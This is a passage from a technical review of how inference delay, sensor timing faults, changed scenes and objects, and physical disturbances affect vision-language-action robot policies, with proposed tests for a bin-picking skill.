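These figures are calculations of what the hardware could achieve, and real software can be much slower. Agouzoul timed SmolVLA, a much smaller model than π0, at 405 ms per chunk on an older consumer graphics card, which would be about 20 steps at 50 Hz.

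The value of d also depends on conventions that differ between papers. *PACT-VLA* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) rounds up, so 35 ms at 30 commands a second counts as two steps instead of one. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the camera's own delay out of d. Rounding down can hide a harmful delay. At ten commands a second, inference times of 5 and 60 ms both give d = 0, yet the policy in *Emergent Dexterity* worked well at 5 ms and badly at 60 ms. Reporting the delay in milliseconds, and stating where it starts and ends, avoids these ambiguities.

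### What goes wrong while the robot keeps moving

A synchronous robot pauses between action chunks, while an asynchronous one continues with the old chunk until the new one is ready. In the simplest asynchronous method, often called naive, the controller discards the first d actions of the new chunk, because their time has passed, and switches to the rest. This avoids pauses but leaves three problems.

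First, the new chunk is based on an image taken d steps earlier, and the arm and the parts may have moved since.

The arm can also jerk when it switches from one chunk of actions to the next. Black and colleagues give the example of an old chunk that takes the arm over an obstacle and a new one that takes it underneath. Either path would work, but switching partway requires a sharp acceleration, and averaging the two paths could send the arm into the obstacle.

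Finally, the robot cannot correct its course within a chunk. In *FASTER*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) calculate how this affects reaction time. The robot reacts after one response time if something changes just before the model receives an image, but only after the next computation if the change comes just afterwards. With a response time of 80 ms and 25 actions per chunk at 50 Hz, an asynchronous robot reacts after 80 to 580 ms. Its average is 330 ms, only 40 ms less than the 370 ms average of a synchronous robot. A part on the belt moves about 10 centimetres in 330 ms, even though the response time spans only 4 actions (d = 4).

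### How much a delay costs

How much a delay lowers success depends strongly on the task. Wen and colleagues took four simulated tasks from LIBERO, a set of tabletop manipulation tasks, and made the target move along a closed path. They added delays of up to 250 ms and ran 200 rollouts for each condition. When the target was almost still, a delay of 200 ms changed the success rate of π0.5, running synchronously, by only a few percentage points. When the target moved at 0.1 metres a second, a delay of 100 ms reduced its success rate at setting a bowl on a moving plate from 71.5 to 40.5 per cent. Its success rate at grasping a moving bowl fell less, from 86.5 to 74.0 per cent.

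The bowl has to land within 3 centimetres of the plate's centre, and the plate moves 2 centimetres in 200 ms. Dropping a package into a moving basket allows much more error because the opening is about 12 centimetres wide. The main problem in that task is the pauses. Waiting 200 ms for each chunk reduced the arm's average approach speed by 34 per cent, so the arm fell behind the basket. Asynchronous execution raised π0.5's success at this speed and delay from 48.5 to 81.5 per cent, and that of the VLA MolmoAct2 from 57 to 92 per cent. GR00T N1.7 improved only from 30 to 32 per cent, so a schedule that works for version 1 may do little for a version 2 with a different design.

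Wen and colleagues found that a delay acts much like a faster target. They multiply the target's speed by a factor

λ = 1 + a(s − s₀)/s₀ + bI/H,

and then read the success rate at that higher speed from a curve measured without delay. Here s is the average age, in control steps, of the observation behind each action, s₀ is the same average without delay, H is the number of actions the robot carries out per chunk, and I is the number of steps it spends waiting for each chunk. The constants a and b describe how sensitive a policy is to old observations and to pauses in a given task.

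For π0.5 setting down the bowl, a is 0.33 and b is 0.32. With five actions per chunk at 20 Hz, s₀ is 2. A synchronous delay of 200 ms adds four steps, so s is 6 and I is 4. The factor is 1 + 0.33 × 2 + 0.32 × 0.8, or about 1.9. With this delay, a plate moving at 5 centimetres a second is as hard to hit as one moving at almost 10 with no delay. For delays left out of the fitting, predictions for π0.5 were typically off by 5.7 percentage points.

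The same trained policy can therefore perform well or badly depending on where it runs. In simulation, with the plate moving at 0.075 metres a second and the best schedule for each arrangement, π0.5 succeeded in 95 per cent of rollouts with the delay of a nearby server over Wi-Fi (38 ms), but in only 41.5 per cent with the delay of a slow cloud server (218 ms).

Some moving tasks tolerate more delay. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a robot sorted objects by weight on a conveyor. Synchronous execution failed, but with naive asynchronous execution the policy succeeded in all 50 trials at 100 ms of delay and in 40 of 50 at 400 ms. A delay limit measured on one task therefore does not reliably predict the limit for another.

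### Four remedies in two simulators

Agouzoul compared four ways to reduce the harm from delay:

- Real-time chunking, the method of Black and colleagues, fixes the first d actions of the new chunk to those the robot will carry out anyway, and has the model fill in the rest so that the motion continues smoothly. It needs no retraining.
- A training-time version teaches the model to continue from actions that are already fixed, so it adds no computation on the robot.
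- VLASH adds up the movements the robot is about to make and gives the policy its estimated future position. The image stays old.
- A2C2 adds a small network that adjusts each action just before execution, using the newest observation.

Agouzoul used two simulators. The first was Kinetix, a set of two-dimensional physics tasks in which the policy receives numbers describing the scene instead of images, and the tests covered ten of its environments. The second was LIBERO, where SmolVLA was the policy and attempted each of 40 tasks ten times at each delay. Delay matters in LIBERO even though the objects stand still, because the arm moves. The simulated robot started each 50-action chunk from its first action, which the policy had chosen for the arm's position d steps earlier. With naive execution, success fell from about 61 per cent without delay to between 10 and 12 per cent at d = 20.

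| Method on LIBERO | No delay | d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | 61% | 10–12% |
| Real-time chunking | 75% | 20% |
| Training-time version, trained on delays up to 8 steps | 60% | 25% |
| VLASH, trained on delays up to 16 steps | 57–61% | 56% |
| A2C2 | 70% | 58% |

VLASH's result is too favourable, and Agouzoul describes it as an upper bound. LIBERO's actions are velocities, so the software could not just add them to the arm's position to predict where it would be. Agouzoul instead followed an existing implementation that reads the true future positions from the demonstration data, which a real robot would not have.

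The best remedy sometimes differed between the two simulators. In Kinetix, A2C2 led at nearly every delay and still solved more than 90 per cent of tasks at d = 8, while naive execution solved fewer than 40 per cent. In LIBERO, real-time chunking was best up to d = 2, and A2C2 led from d = 4. The training-time version was nearly insensitive to delay in Kinetix but lost more than half of its success rate in LIBERO when trained on delays of up to eight steps. SmolVLA's longer chunks may be part of the reason.

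Real-time chunking also led in LIBERO when there was no delay, so that lead cannot come from correcting delay. Its settings allowed a new computation after as few as ten actions, so it may have led because it used newer images. It also takes extra computing time. On one card, it raised the time needed for a chunk from 405 ms to 470 ms, which adds three control steps at 50 Hz.

The duration of a 20-step delay also depends on the control rate. It lasts 0.4 seconds at 50 Hz, but one second at the 20 Hz that Wen and colleagues used for LIBERO. The drop to 10 per cent therefore does not show what a 0.4-second delay would do.

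A more recent comparison, *JEPA-Tuner* (Qu, Xie and colleagues, 2026), tested several remedies on LIBERO with two VLAs and ranked them in yet another order. The paper's own method trains the policy to predict what its internal description of the scene will be when the next chunk begins.

| Method | π0.5, 5 steps | π0.5, 10 steps | π0.5, 15 steps | SmolVLA, 5 steps | SmolVLA, 15 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
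| Naive | 94.5% | 73.5% | 32.4% | 77.6% | 53.8% |
| Real-time chunking | 89.2% | 72.5% | 31.1% | 59.6% | 57.3% |
| Training-time version | 94.5% | 74.4% | 34.6% | 64.5% | 58.3% |
| VLASH | 52.5% | 45.7% | 22.2% | 76.3% | 61.3% |
| JEPA-Tuner | 95.8% | 85.4% | 58.2% | 77.3% | 72.1% |

Real-time chunking did no better than naive execution with π0.5, and VLASH did much worse. JEPA-Tuner performed best at long delays, but its developers also ran the comparison.

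Even the naive results differ between studies. With π0.5 on LIBERO, Zhu and colleagues report 60 per cent success at a delay of four steps, whereas Qu and colleagues report 94.5 per cent at five. The robot carried out five actions per chunk in the first study and ten in the second, and the trained models may also differ. A sandbox report that gives only the success rate at a given delay therefore leaves out details that can affect the result more than the delay does.

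### Trials on real robots

Black and colleagues tested real-time chunking with π0.5 on a two-armed robot, in 480 rollouts of six tasks that included folding laundry, plugging in a network cable and lighting a candle with a match. They ran the robot with its normal delay of about six steps and with an extra 100 or 200 ms, which raised the delay to about 11 or 16 steps. Their main measure was throughput, the share of a task completed divided by the time taken. Real-time chunking lost no throughput with the added delay, while synchronous execution lost more with each increase. Averaging overlapping chunks made the arms shake so much at both added delays that the robot's protective stop switched them off.

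In most of these tasks the robot could retry until the time limit, and synchronous execution often reached a final score similar to that of real-time chunking but took longer. The exception was the match task, which required precision and allowed no second attempt. Real-time chunking succeeded clearly more often on that task. A success rate measured with a generous time limit can therefore hide much of the harm from delay.

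Zhu and colleagues use the waiting time to choose between several chunks. Their method, PACT-VLA, works as follows:

1. The model starts generating four candidate chunks from the current image, while the robot continues with the old chunk.
2. One control step before the switch, the system takes a new image.
3. The same model scores how well each candidate fits the new image, and the robot carries out the best one.

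They ran 50 trials per method on each of three tasks: toasting bread, loading a dishwasher and scooping coffee beans. With the same trained model, average success rose from 60 per cent under naive execution to 82 per cent. Choosing between four candidates with the old image gave only 64.7 per cent, so most of the gain came from the newer observation. The trials used the system's own delay, so they do not show how the benefit would change on a slower connection.

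Qu and colleagues varied the delay on real robots, using SmolVLA and 20 trials per condition. In one set-up, a small arm in Minnesota used a server in New York with a response time of 0.8 to 0.9 seconds, so the controller requested each chunk one second before it was due. With this one-second lead, naive execution placed a cube in a tray in 65 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent when requests went out half a second ahead. In a harder version with a second cube, the success rates were 45 and 35 per cent, respectively. Twenty trials are too few to suggest that a longer delay helps, but the extra half second did not ruin performance with stationary objects.

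The training-time version of real-time chunking had the smallest jumps between chunks in all eight conditions, but smoother motion did not guarantee success. When a larger robot had to insert a toy banana into a box, with requests made 0.67 seconds ahead, this method succeeded in 80 per cent of trials, while the jerkier naive method succeeded in all of them. Qu and colleagues suggest that a policy trained to continue its previous movement may be slow to change it when necessary.

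### Varying delays, lost frames and mismatched clocks

All of these tests either kept the delay nearly constant or used the delay the system already had. Agouzoul calls this a limitation, because real delays change with network traffic, other programs and the complexity of the input.

Wang, Clark and Song (2026), in *Chronos Policy*, varied the timing deliberately. Their policy receives the time each sensor reading was taken and the time each action will start. They compared it with an ordinary Diffusion Policy, which treats its inputs as evenly spaced in time. The simulated tasks included picking objects from a moving belt and pivoting, which meant tilting an object upright using cameras and force sensors. The table gives success rates over 450 rollouts per condition.

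| Timing during the test | Belt, ordinary policy | Belt, Chronos | Pivoting, ordinary policy | Pivoting, Chronos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 73.1% | 82.0% | 61.6% | 69.3% |
| Cameras and position sensors at 12.5–33 Hz, readings up to 50 ms late | 15.6% | 77.6% | 64.0% | 64.9% |
| Sensors as slow as 1 Hz, readings up to 100 ms late | 0.0% | 45.6% | 43.6% | 48.0% |
| Inference delay between 0 and 200 ms | 1.8% | 76.4% | 51.3% | 60.2% |
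| Slow sensors and inference delay together | 0.0% | 32.7% | 19.6% | 38.4% |

The ordinary policy would have passed a sandbox test with regular timing and then failed nearly every time on the belt. Bad timing sometimes caused failures with stationary objects too. In an assembly task, the policy's success rate fell from 75.3 per cent to zero when slow sensors were combined with delay, although in a threading task it fell only from 89.3 to 77.3 per cent.

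Training on irregular timing was not enough by itself. When Wang and colleagues trained the ordinary policy this way without giving it the times, its average success on the belt rose from 6.3 to 26.9 per cent under irregular timing but fell from 73.1 to 53.6 per cent under regular timing. In pivoting, its success under regular timing halved. Without the times, the policy could not distinguish between different movements that produced the same sequence of readings.

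The researchers ran 10 to 20 trials per condition on a real robot and gave half credit for partial success. With irregular sensor timing, the ordinary policy's score for inserting a peg fell from 95 to 65 per cent. With real-time chunking added, the policy's score fell from 85 to 40 per cent. Chronos's score fell from 100 to 75 per cent. Real-time chunking allows for computing time, but not for cameras and force sensors that deliver data at irregular moments.

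These experiments do not compare a varying delay with a constant one of the same average length. A delay that varies between 0 and 200 ms is also longer on average than no delay, so it is impossible to tell from the results how much of the drop in performance came from the variation. Slow sensors are also only a rough substitute for lost frames, because a camera that runs steadily at 5 Hz gives the policy different information from one that runs at 20 Hz and freezes for half a second.

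There is even less evidence on mismatched clocks. *EgoThumb* (2026) describes a wearable robotic thumb whose software normally works out the joint position at the moment the camera took the image. When the researchers used the latest joint position instead, the success rate fell to zero. But they also switched off the correction for computing delay in the same test, so either change could have caused the failure.

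Training data may contain very few timing faults or lost frames. In the recordings for *HiFi-UMI* (2026), the sensors' timing differed by less than 40 microseconds, and the six cameras lost fewer than one frame in 270,000. Data this clean make training easier, but they give a policy almost no examples of missing images to learn from.

Few published tests of learned manipulation skills appear to delete individual frames, freeze one camera or shift one sensor's clock while leaving everything else unchanged. Results for constant delay cannot replace such tests, because several remedies depend on knowing the delay in advance. Black and colleagues' controller plans for the longest delay it has recently recorded, and Qu and colleagues request each chunk early enough to cover the slowest response they measured. Both methods turn a moderately varying delay into a longer but steadier one, but neither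 can restore a lost image or correct a wrong time stamp.

### What a timing test should record

A timing test has to record the actual delay. *Alpha* (2026) tested robots directed by language models, with requested sensor delays of up to 1.5 seconds. The software stored only half a second of past readings, so the actual delay never exceeded 0.5 seconds. Both planners succeeded in all 15 trials. The old reading put the block 2.5 centimetres from its true position, and the gripper could tolerate an error of about 3.5 centimetres. Without the record of actual delays, the result would have looked like evidence that the robot could handle a 1.5-second delay.

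A single late chunk can spoil a grasp, so average delays are not enough either. Zhu and colleagues report the 99th percentile, the time within which 99 per cent of computations finish. On one graphics card it was 64.8 ms, just under the 66.7 ms that two control steps allow. At two chunks a second, about one computation a minute would take longer than 64.8 ms. Other programs running on a factory computer could make late responses more frequent.

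For the bin-picking skill, the developers could measure timing on the computer and network that the robot will use, with all the usual programs running, for at least a full shift. For each chunk, the log should contain:

- the times at which each camera took its image, the computer received it, the policy started and finished, and the arm began to follow the command;
- the number of missing and repeated frames, including how many occurred in a row;
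- the difference between the sensors' clocks, checked against an event that all of them detect, such as a tap on the gripper;
- the number of actions predicted and carried out, and what the controller did with actions that arrived too late.

Shadow operation can supply most of these measurements, but to measure how the delays affect the picks, the developers have to let version 2 control an arm in a sandbox where time keeps running. They can add delays of 0, 50, 100, 200 and 400 ms in random order and plot the success rate and picks per hour against the actual delay. They should keep the normal time limit, because pauses also reduce output. Wen and colleagues' formula could reduce the number of settings to test, although with only a few measurements its typical error rose to about 8 percentage points for π0.5 and 11 for the other two policies.

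The developers should use separate runs to compare a constant delay of 100 ms with delays that vary between 0 and 200 ms around the same average. In other runs, they should remove single frames, freeze one camera for half a second, and shift one sensor's clock by a known amount. If version 2's success rate starts to fall at a delay of 120 ms and one response in a hundred takes 180 ms at the working bin, they need a faster computer, a slower belt, or a rule that stops the arm when an image is too old.

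## Experiments with changed objects, scenes and disturbances

Even with perfect timing, version 2 of the bin-picking skill will encounter parts, lamps and accidents that were absent from the test cell. Different kinds of change can affect a policy in very different ways, so researchers often vary them one at a time. The table compares the main kinds with the standard version of LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in several of the delay tests. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same objects, scenery and instructions as its training tasks, and that only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts too small to notice.

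| What changes | Example at the bin | Standard LIBERO test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape, size, weight or friction of objects | A new supplier's bolts, with an oily film | As in training |
| Position of objects | Parts heaped in one corner | Tiny shifts |
| Robot's starting pose or table height | The arm starts above the tray | As in training |
| Lighting, background or camera pose | Low sun; someone knocks the camera | As in training |
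| Wording of the instruction | "Fetch the screws" instead of "pick up the bolts" | As in training |
| Events during the task | Someone bumps the arm; a part slips | None |

Some sandboxes vary more than this, as RoboDojo's randomised scenes did, but a high score on the standard test covers only the tiny shifts.

### One change at a time

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang et al., 2025) tested ten VLAs on LIBERO tasks with one kind of change at a time. Camera changes, for example, included moving it up to twice as far away or turning it by 2 to 10 degrees. The table gives success rates in per cent for five models and the average of all ten.

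| Model | No change | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Image noise | Object layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| The same without a wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
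| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| Average of the ten models | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 65.3 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 50.8 | 60.9 |

Changing the camera position or the arm's starting pose lowered success rates the most. Both change how the camera image relates to the movement the arm has to make, whereas a new background leaves the correct movement unchanged. A wrist camera helped because it keeps a close view of the object. When Fei and colleagues blacked out the other camera, three models still succeeded in 43 to 67 per cent of rollouts.

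The layout figures combine the effects of adding objects to the scene and moving the target. Several models coped well with the extra objects but did much worse when the target moved. Zhou and colleagues found the same weakness in a more extreme form. OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in over 90 per cent of standard rollouts but in none once the object had moved by more than 0.2 of the simulator's length units. π0.5 tolerated shifts of up to about 0.4 units. The gripper often went to the object's training position. Even when the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot tried to grasp it there.

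A policy that finds the bottle and one that repeats a memorised movement can therefore get the same score on the standard test. For the bin, a few rollouts with parts placed far from their usual positions would distinguish the two.

### The wording of instructions

Rewording the instructions was one of the less harmful changes in Fei and colleagues' tests, partly because the instructions sometimes had little effect on what the robot did. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded about as often with no instruction. When the instruction named a different object in the same scene, the success rate fell almost to zero because the robot tended to carry out the original task.

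Other models depend heavily on the exact wording of instructions. In *Rephrase Before You Act* (Watts and Cui, 2026), π0.5 turned on a stove every time when told to "switch on the stove", but only 2 per cent of the time when told to "switch on the hot plate". According to *CoBoVLA* (2026), models that succeed in 97 to 99 per cent of rollouts with standard instructions succeed in only 46 to 76 per cent on LIBERO-Para, a set of paraphrases. Good performance with changed images does not guarantee good performance with paraphrases. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), Cosmos Policy ranked second for robustness to other changes but fifth for paraphrases.

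Watts and Cui reduced failures caused by the wording of instructions without retraining the policy. They scored many phrasings of a few tasks, had a language model turn the results into 10 to 20 rules, and used those rules to rewrite each new instruction. On LIBERO tasks that π0.5 had been trained on, the success rate rose from 93.6 to 97.8 per cent. Developers of the bin-picking software can avoid the problem altogether if the software always sends the same sentence. If operators type their own instructions, the test needs to include their phrasing.

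### Newer models and broader training data

Newer models' performance drops much less on LIBERO-Plus. In Fei and colleagues' original comparison, the best existing model, OpenVLA-OFT, scored 69.6 per cent overall across all the changes. By June 2026, *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reported 84.6 per cent for π0.5. In October, *ΔWAM* (2026) reported 87.8 per cent for its own model, compared with 98.2 per cent without any changes.

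The progress is uneven, and a good overall score can hide a nearly complete failure on one factor. Fei and colleagues trained OpenVLA-OFT further on more than 20,000 successful simulated rollouts in varied scenes. This raised success from 55.6 to 92.8 per cent when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7 to 30.3 per cent with a new starting pose. *ΔWAM* reports 96.2 per cent success with new starting poses, but states that its method does not by itself solve changes of viewpoint or large rearrangements. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural*, the new model's success fell to 9.8 per cent when the camera moved.

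The total also depends on which changes the benchmark includes. In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested seven models under 22 changes, each at three strengths. Success rates fell from 79–97 per cent to 40–63 per cent. π0.5 did best at 62.7 per cent, about 22 points below its LIBERO-Plus total. *LIBERO-MOR* includes faults that LIBERO-Plus lacks, such as blocked views, wrong readings of the gripper's position and late commands. Blocked views were the most harmful, reducing success to a third of its normal rate on average.

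Models with similar scores under normal conditions had different weaknesses. GR00T N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in 95 per cent of unchanged rollouts, but GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 57 per cent of changed ones and AVA-VLA in 50 per cent. Motion blur left one model with 2 per cent of its normal success rate and another with 69 per cent. If version 2 has a new architecture, the developers should repeat all the tests, including those that version 1 passed easily.

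Which change reduces success most depends on the size of each change and on the robot's equipment. *LIBERO-RIG* (2026) varied the hardware set-up. At its third severity level, eight models averaged 45 per cent success with the camera in a new position, 69 per cent with the robot's base moved and 85 per cent with a different table height. In *RoboLab* (2026), success often required the wrist camera to stay close to its usual pose, while the external camera could move further. Neither result shows how many millimetres each of version 2's cameras could move at the bin before the skill failed, so the developers have to measure this.

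### Shape, weight and friction

Most of these tests change how the scene looks or where things are. Contact with the object gets less attention, although small differences in shape can matter a great deal. Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, search for troublesome shapes as follows:

1. A vision-language model, or a person, chooses points on the object's surface that could plausibly be in a different place.
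2. Software moves those points and bends the surrounding surface smoothly.
3. The policy attempts the task with each new shape in simulation.
4. The search keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, varies them and repeats the test.

With some of the resulting shapes, a real arm's success rate fell from 90 per cent to as little as 22.5 per cent. Further training on one of these shapes restored success with that shape to as much as 90 per cent. The search targets the worst plausible shapes, so its results do not measure how often a supplier would deliver one.

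Changes in weight can reveal differences between policies that otherwise look equally good. *PiHand* (2026) compared three ways to train a simulated hand to move objects. When the objects were four times as heavy as normal, one method lost 12 per cent of its success rate and the others lost 53 and 67 per cent. Changes in friction affected all three about equally, and higher friction made grasping easier. These results come from one training run per method, but they suggest a simple test for the bin, which is to fill some of the hollow parts with metal and check whether the gripper still holds them.

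### Tests on real robots

An early factor-by-factor study on hardware found a similar order of difficulty to the simulations. Xie, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing the Generalization Gap in Imitation Learning for Visual Robotic Manipulation*, had a mobile robot pick named objects from a cabinet top, with 12 trials for each new condition:

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No change | 91.7% |
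| New background | 88.9% |
| New lighting | 83.3% |
| New surrounding objects | 80.6% |
| New table texture | 52.8% |
| New camera angle | 45.8% |

The researchers used the same patterned paper for the backgrounds and the table, so the pattern's location accounts for the difference between those two results. The training data contained many backgrounds but only three tables and one camera angle, which may explain part of the ranking. In simulation, training in 100 environments instead of 5 reduced the largest drop from about 40 points to under 10.

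Xie and colleagues also tested changes in combination. A new table texture together with a new background gave 55.6 per cent success, about the same as the new texture alone. In simulation, the success rate for 16 of 21 pairs of changes was within 6 per cent of the rate for the harder change alone. With OpenVLA-OFT, Fei and colleagues found that combined changes reduced success by more than their separate effects would predict. For example, if two changes each leave a policy with 80 per cent of its normal success rate, independent effects would leave it with 64 per cent under both. Xie and colleagues' results would suggest about 80 per cent, and Fei and colleagues' results less than 64. The studies used different policies and different changes, so neither pattern can be assumed to hold at the bin. Low sun and a displaced camera need a joint test if they are likely to occur together.

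The same change can also affect some tasks much more than others. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested real robots with cameras in positions not used in training. An ordinary policy placed headphones on a stand in 5 of 30 trials, while a policy trained to choose consistent actions from different views succeeded in 14. With a laptop lid, which is larger and guides the movement through contact, the same method succeeded in all 30 trials.

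Testing every combination of conditions on a real robot soon becomes impractical. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (Liao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) varied the object's position on an 11 × 11 grid, the table height and the camera view, which gave hundreds of combinations per task. After each trial, a statistical model predicted scores for the untested combinations and selected the next trial to make those predictions less uncertain. Across 2,331 real trials on three tasks, this method typically needed 20–40% fewer trials than random selection. It produces a map of where the policy works, which is more useful than a single average score for deciding where to place a bin.

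### Predicting failures from edited images

Red teaming means deliberately searching for a system's weaknesses. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, try to find a policy's weaknesses without setting up each changed scene. Their method has four steps:

1. An image-editing model alters recorded images from the start of a task, for example by adding a person beside the table. A vision-language model rejects poor edits.
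2. The policy processes each edited image, and software measures how far the policy's internal description of it lies from its descriptions of training images.
3. The software flags images beyond a threshold, which it sets so that the flagged share of ordinary images matches the policy's normal failure rate.
4. The share of edited images that remain unflagged becomes the predicted success rate.

For a policy that normally succeeds 65 per cent of the time, the threshold would flag 35 per cent of the ordinary images. If it flagged 90 per cent of the images edited to show a different table height, the predicted success rate would be 10 per cent.

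Majumdar and colleagues checked the predictions in more than 500 real trials, with two policies and 12 changes in lighting, background, nearby objects and table height. The rank correlation between predicted and real success was 0.8 for the first policy and 0.7 for the second, and the average errors were 10 and 19 percentage points. A success rate near 50 per cent measured in 20 trials is off by about 9 points on average by chance alone. Chance could therefore explain most of the first policy's error, but probably not all of the second's.

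Changing the table height by a few centimetres reduced one policy's success rate from about 65 to 10 per cent, while a person standing close to the table made little difference. The method predicted this correctly, though the researchers thought people might get it wrong. They then collected about 100 new demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the method predicted the lowest success. Training on these demonstrations made the success rate in those conditions two to seven times as high.

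Editing the lighting did not change the objects' shadows, and edits to the overhead and wrist images could disagree about an added object's shape. Real images of the changed scenes still gave average errors of 20 and 21 points, although there were only about 20 images per change. The method is also open-loop and uses only the first image of each rollout, so it cannot capture a part slipping later. Nor can it detect changes that don't alter the image, such as a heavier object.

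In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team tested policies in closed loop inside a learned video model, starting from scenes changed by an image editor. The team recreated the edited scenes with real objects and checked its predictions for both edited and ordinary scenes in more than 1,600 real trials. For one policy, predicted and real success rates across the kinds of change had a correlation (r) of 0.86 and a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.06. An unfamiliar object to pick up lowered success the most in both the predictions and the real trials. The predicted success rates were too low, and the correlation covers only a handful of conditions. The videos also showed why the policy failed. When told to put a pink brush in a bowl, it reached for a familiar banana.

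### Pushes, slips and objects that move

A scene can also change after the robot has begun to move. In *LIBERO-MAX*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) ran each simulated task twice, with identical actions until just before the grasp. At that point they changed one thing in the second run and let the policy continue. They tested 14 policies with 8,000 pairs of runs each, and the change lowered success rates by 11 to 26 percentage points. With the change, each policy still completed between 44 and 79 per cent of the tasks it had completed without it.

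| Change during the task | Loss of success across the 14 policies |
|---|---|
| Target or destination moves | 21–52 points |
| Camera moves or image becomes noisy | 13–50 points |
| Lighting, textures or clutter change | 1–16 points |
| Obstacle appears | 2–8 points |

Having the policies observe the scene more often changed the losses but did not eliminate them. A more recent image does not help if the policy cannot respond correctly to the situation it shows.

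*CALVIN-MAX* (Pakdamansavoji, 2026) added a third run in which the change was already present when the affected instruction began. This separates the difficulty of the new scene from that of being interrupted. Across ten policies, image changes lowered performance by 5.4 points less when they occurred during the movement, apparently because the arm had already covered part of the distance. The timing of physical changes made no detectable difference. Moving the parts before each sandbox rollout may therefore give a reasonable estimate of what happens when someone moves them during a pick, at least for policies and tasks like these.

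In the same simulations, a push on the robot's arm lowered performance by 5.6 points when it took effect, and a block slipping from the gripper lowered it by 4.9. A larger displacement can reduce performance much more. *CarryOn* (2026) reports that a policy completed only 26 of 200 simulated rollouts after an object it had already grasped was moved 12 centimetres.

Some real robots recover very well from disturbances. *RL-100* (2025) describes policies improved through reinforcement learning on the robot. People pulled at a towel while the robot folded it, pushed and dragged a box, and turned an object the opposite way while the robot unscrewed it. The average success rate was 96 per cent. These policies were trained on the particular tasks, so the result does not carry over to a general VLA trained only on demonstrations, but it does show that poor recovery is not inherent in learned skills.

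A person cannot push equally hard every time, which makes comparisons between policies less reliable. The real collision tests in *Imagining Recovery* (2026) avoid this by using the robot's controller to produce each jolt, which the software records and repeats exactly for the other method. Developers could test versions 1 and 2 the same way, with jolts during the approach, grasp and carry.

### When the mix of objects changes

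Suppose version 2 succeeds with 95 per cent of common parts and 60 per cent of odd ones. If odd parts make up 10 per cent of the test load, the overall success rate is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%.

If they make up 40 per cent of the load at the working bin, it is

0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 60% = 81%.

The success rate has fallen by 10.5 points, although the skill has not changed. Someone who compared only the totals might wrongly blame the new site's cameras or network.

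If the test log records the type of each part, the developers can predict this drop before deployment. They multiply the success rate for each type by its expected share at the new site and add the results. Importance weighting by part type, instead of by action, gives the same estimate. In one test of 200 picks, the robot succeeded on 171 of 180 common parts and 12 of 20 odd ones. Each common pick gets a weight of 0.6/0.9, or 0.667, and each odd pick a weight of 0.4/0.1, or 4. The estimate is (171 × 0.667 + 12 × 4)/200, which is again 81 per cent.

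The 20 picks of odd parts now strongly affect the overall estimate. Twelve successes in 20 are compatible with a true rate from about 39 to 78 per cent, which puts the overall estimate between 72 and 88 per cent even if the rate for common parts is exact. Additional tests on odd parts would narrow that range much faster than additional tests on common parts. If the test had included no odd parts, reweighting would have been impossible.

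Reweighting also assumes that version 2's success rate with each type of part is the same at both sites. Suppose its success rate with odd parts is 80 per cent when they are dry and 20 per cent when they are oily. In the test, one odd part in three was oily, which gives the recorded average of 60 per cent. At the new site, two in three are oily, so the average for odd parts falls to 40 per cent and the overall success rate is 73 per cent. The reweighted estimate is still 81 per cent, because nobody recorded which parts were oily. A similar unrecorded change may explain why the shirt-folding policy stopped working after its laboratory was reorganised.

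Even a complete record of each part may not show how parts affect one another. If odd parts tangle with common ones, the robot will also succeed less often with common parts in a bin with 40 per cent odd parts. To catch both unrecorded properties and interactions between parts, the developers can test whole bins taken at random from the new site's deliveries, without cleaning or sorting the parts. These bins will include oil, tangles and other unrecorded conditions in roughly their usual proportions, though those proportions may change after release.

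## Experiments on longer tasks

A longer task can have more stages or run continuously for more hours. Over many hours, parts wear and the light changes, and the evidence on such long runs comes mainly from deployed robots. Extra stages can cause failures within minutes, because each stage starts with the arm and objects wherever the previous one left them.

Suppose version 2 of the bin-picking skill has to pack small boxes by laying a washer in each box, standing a bolt beside it and closing the lid. A washer that lands in the middle of the box counts as a success for the first step, but it may leave no room for the bolt. Even a well-placed washer changes what the camera sees, and the developers may have used empty boxes when they demonstrated placing the bolt.

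### A potato in the bowl

In *BOSS*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied the change in the camera image separately. One skill in their simulator moves a bowl to a cabinet, and all its demonstrations show an empty bowl. In a longer task, the previous skill has already put a potato in the bowl. The potato does not prevent the move, but the policy may fail because the image is unfamiliar. Yang and colleagues use the term "observation space shift" for changes made by earlier skills that are irrelevant to the current skill but visible to its camera.

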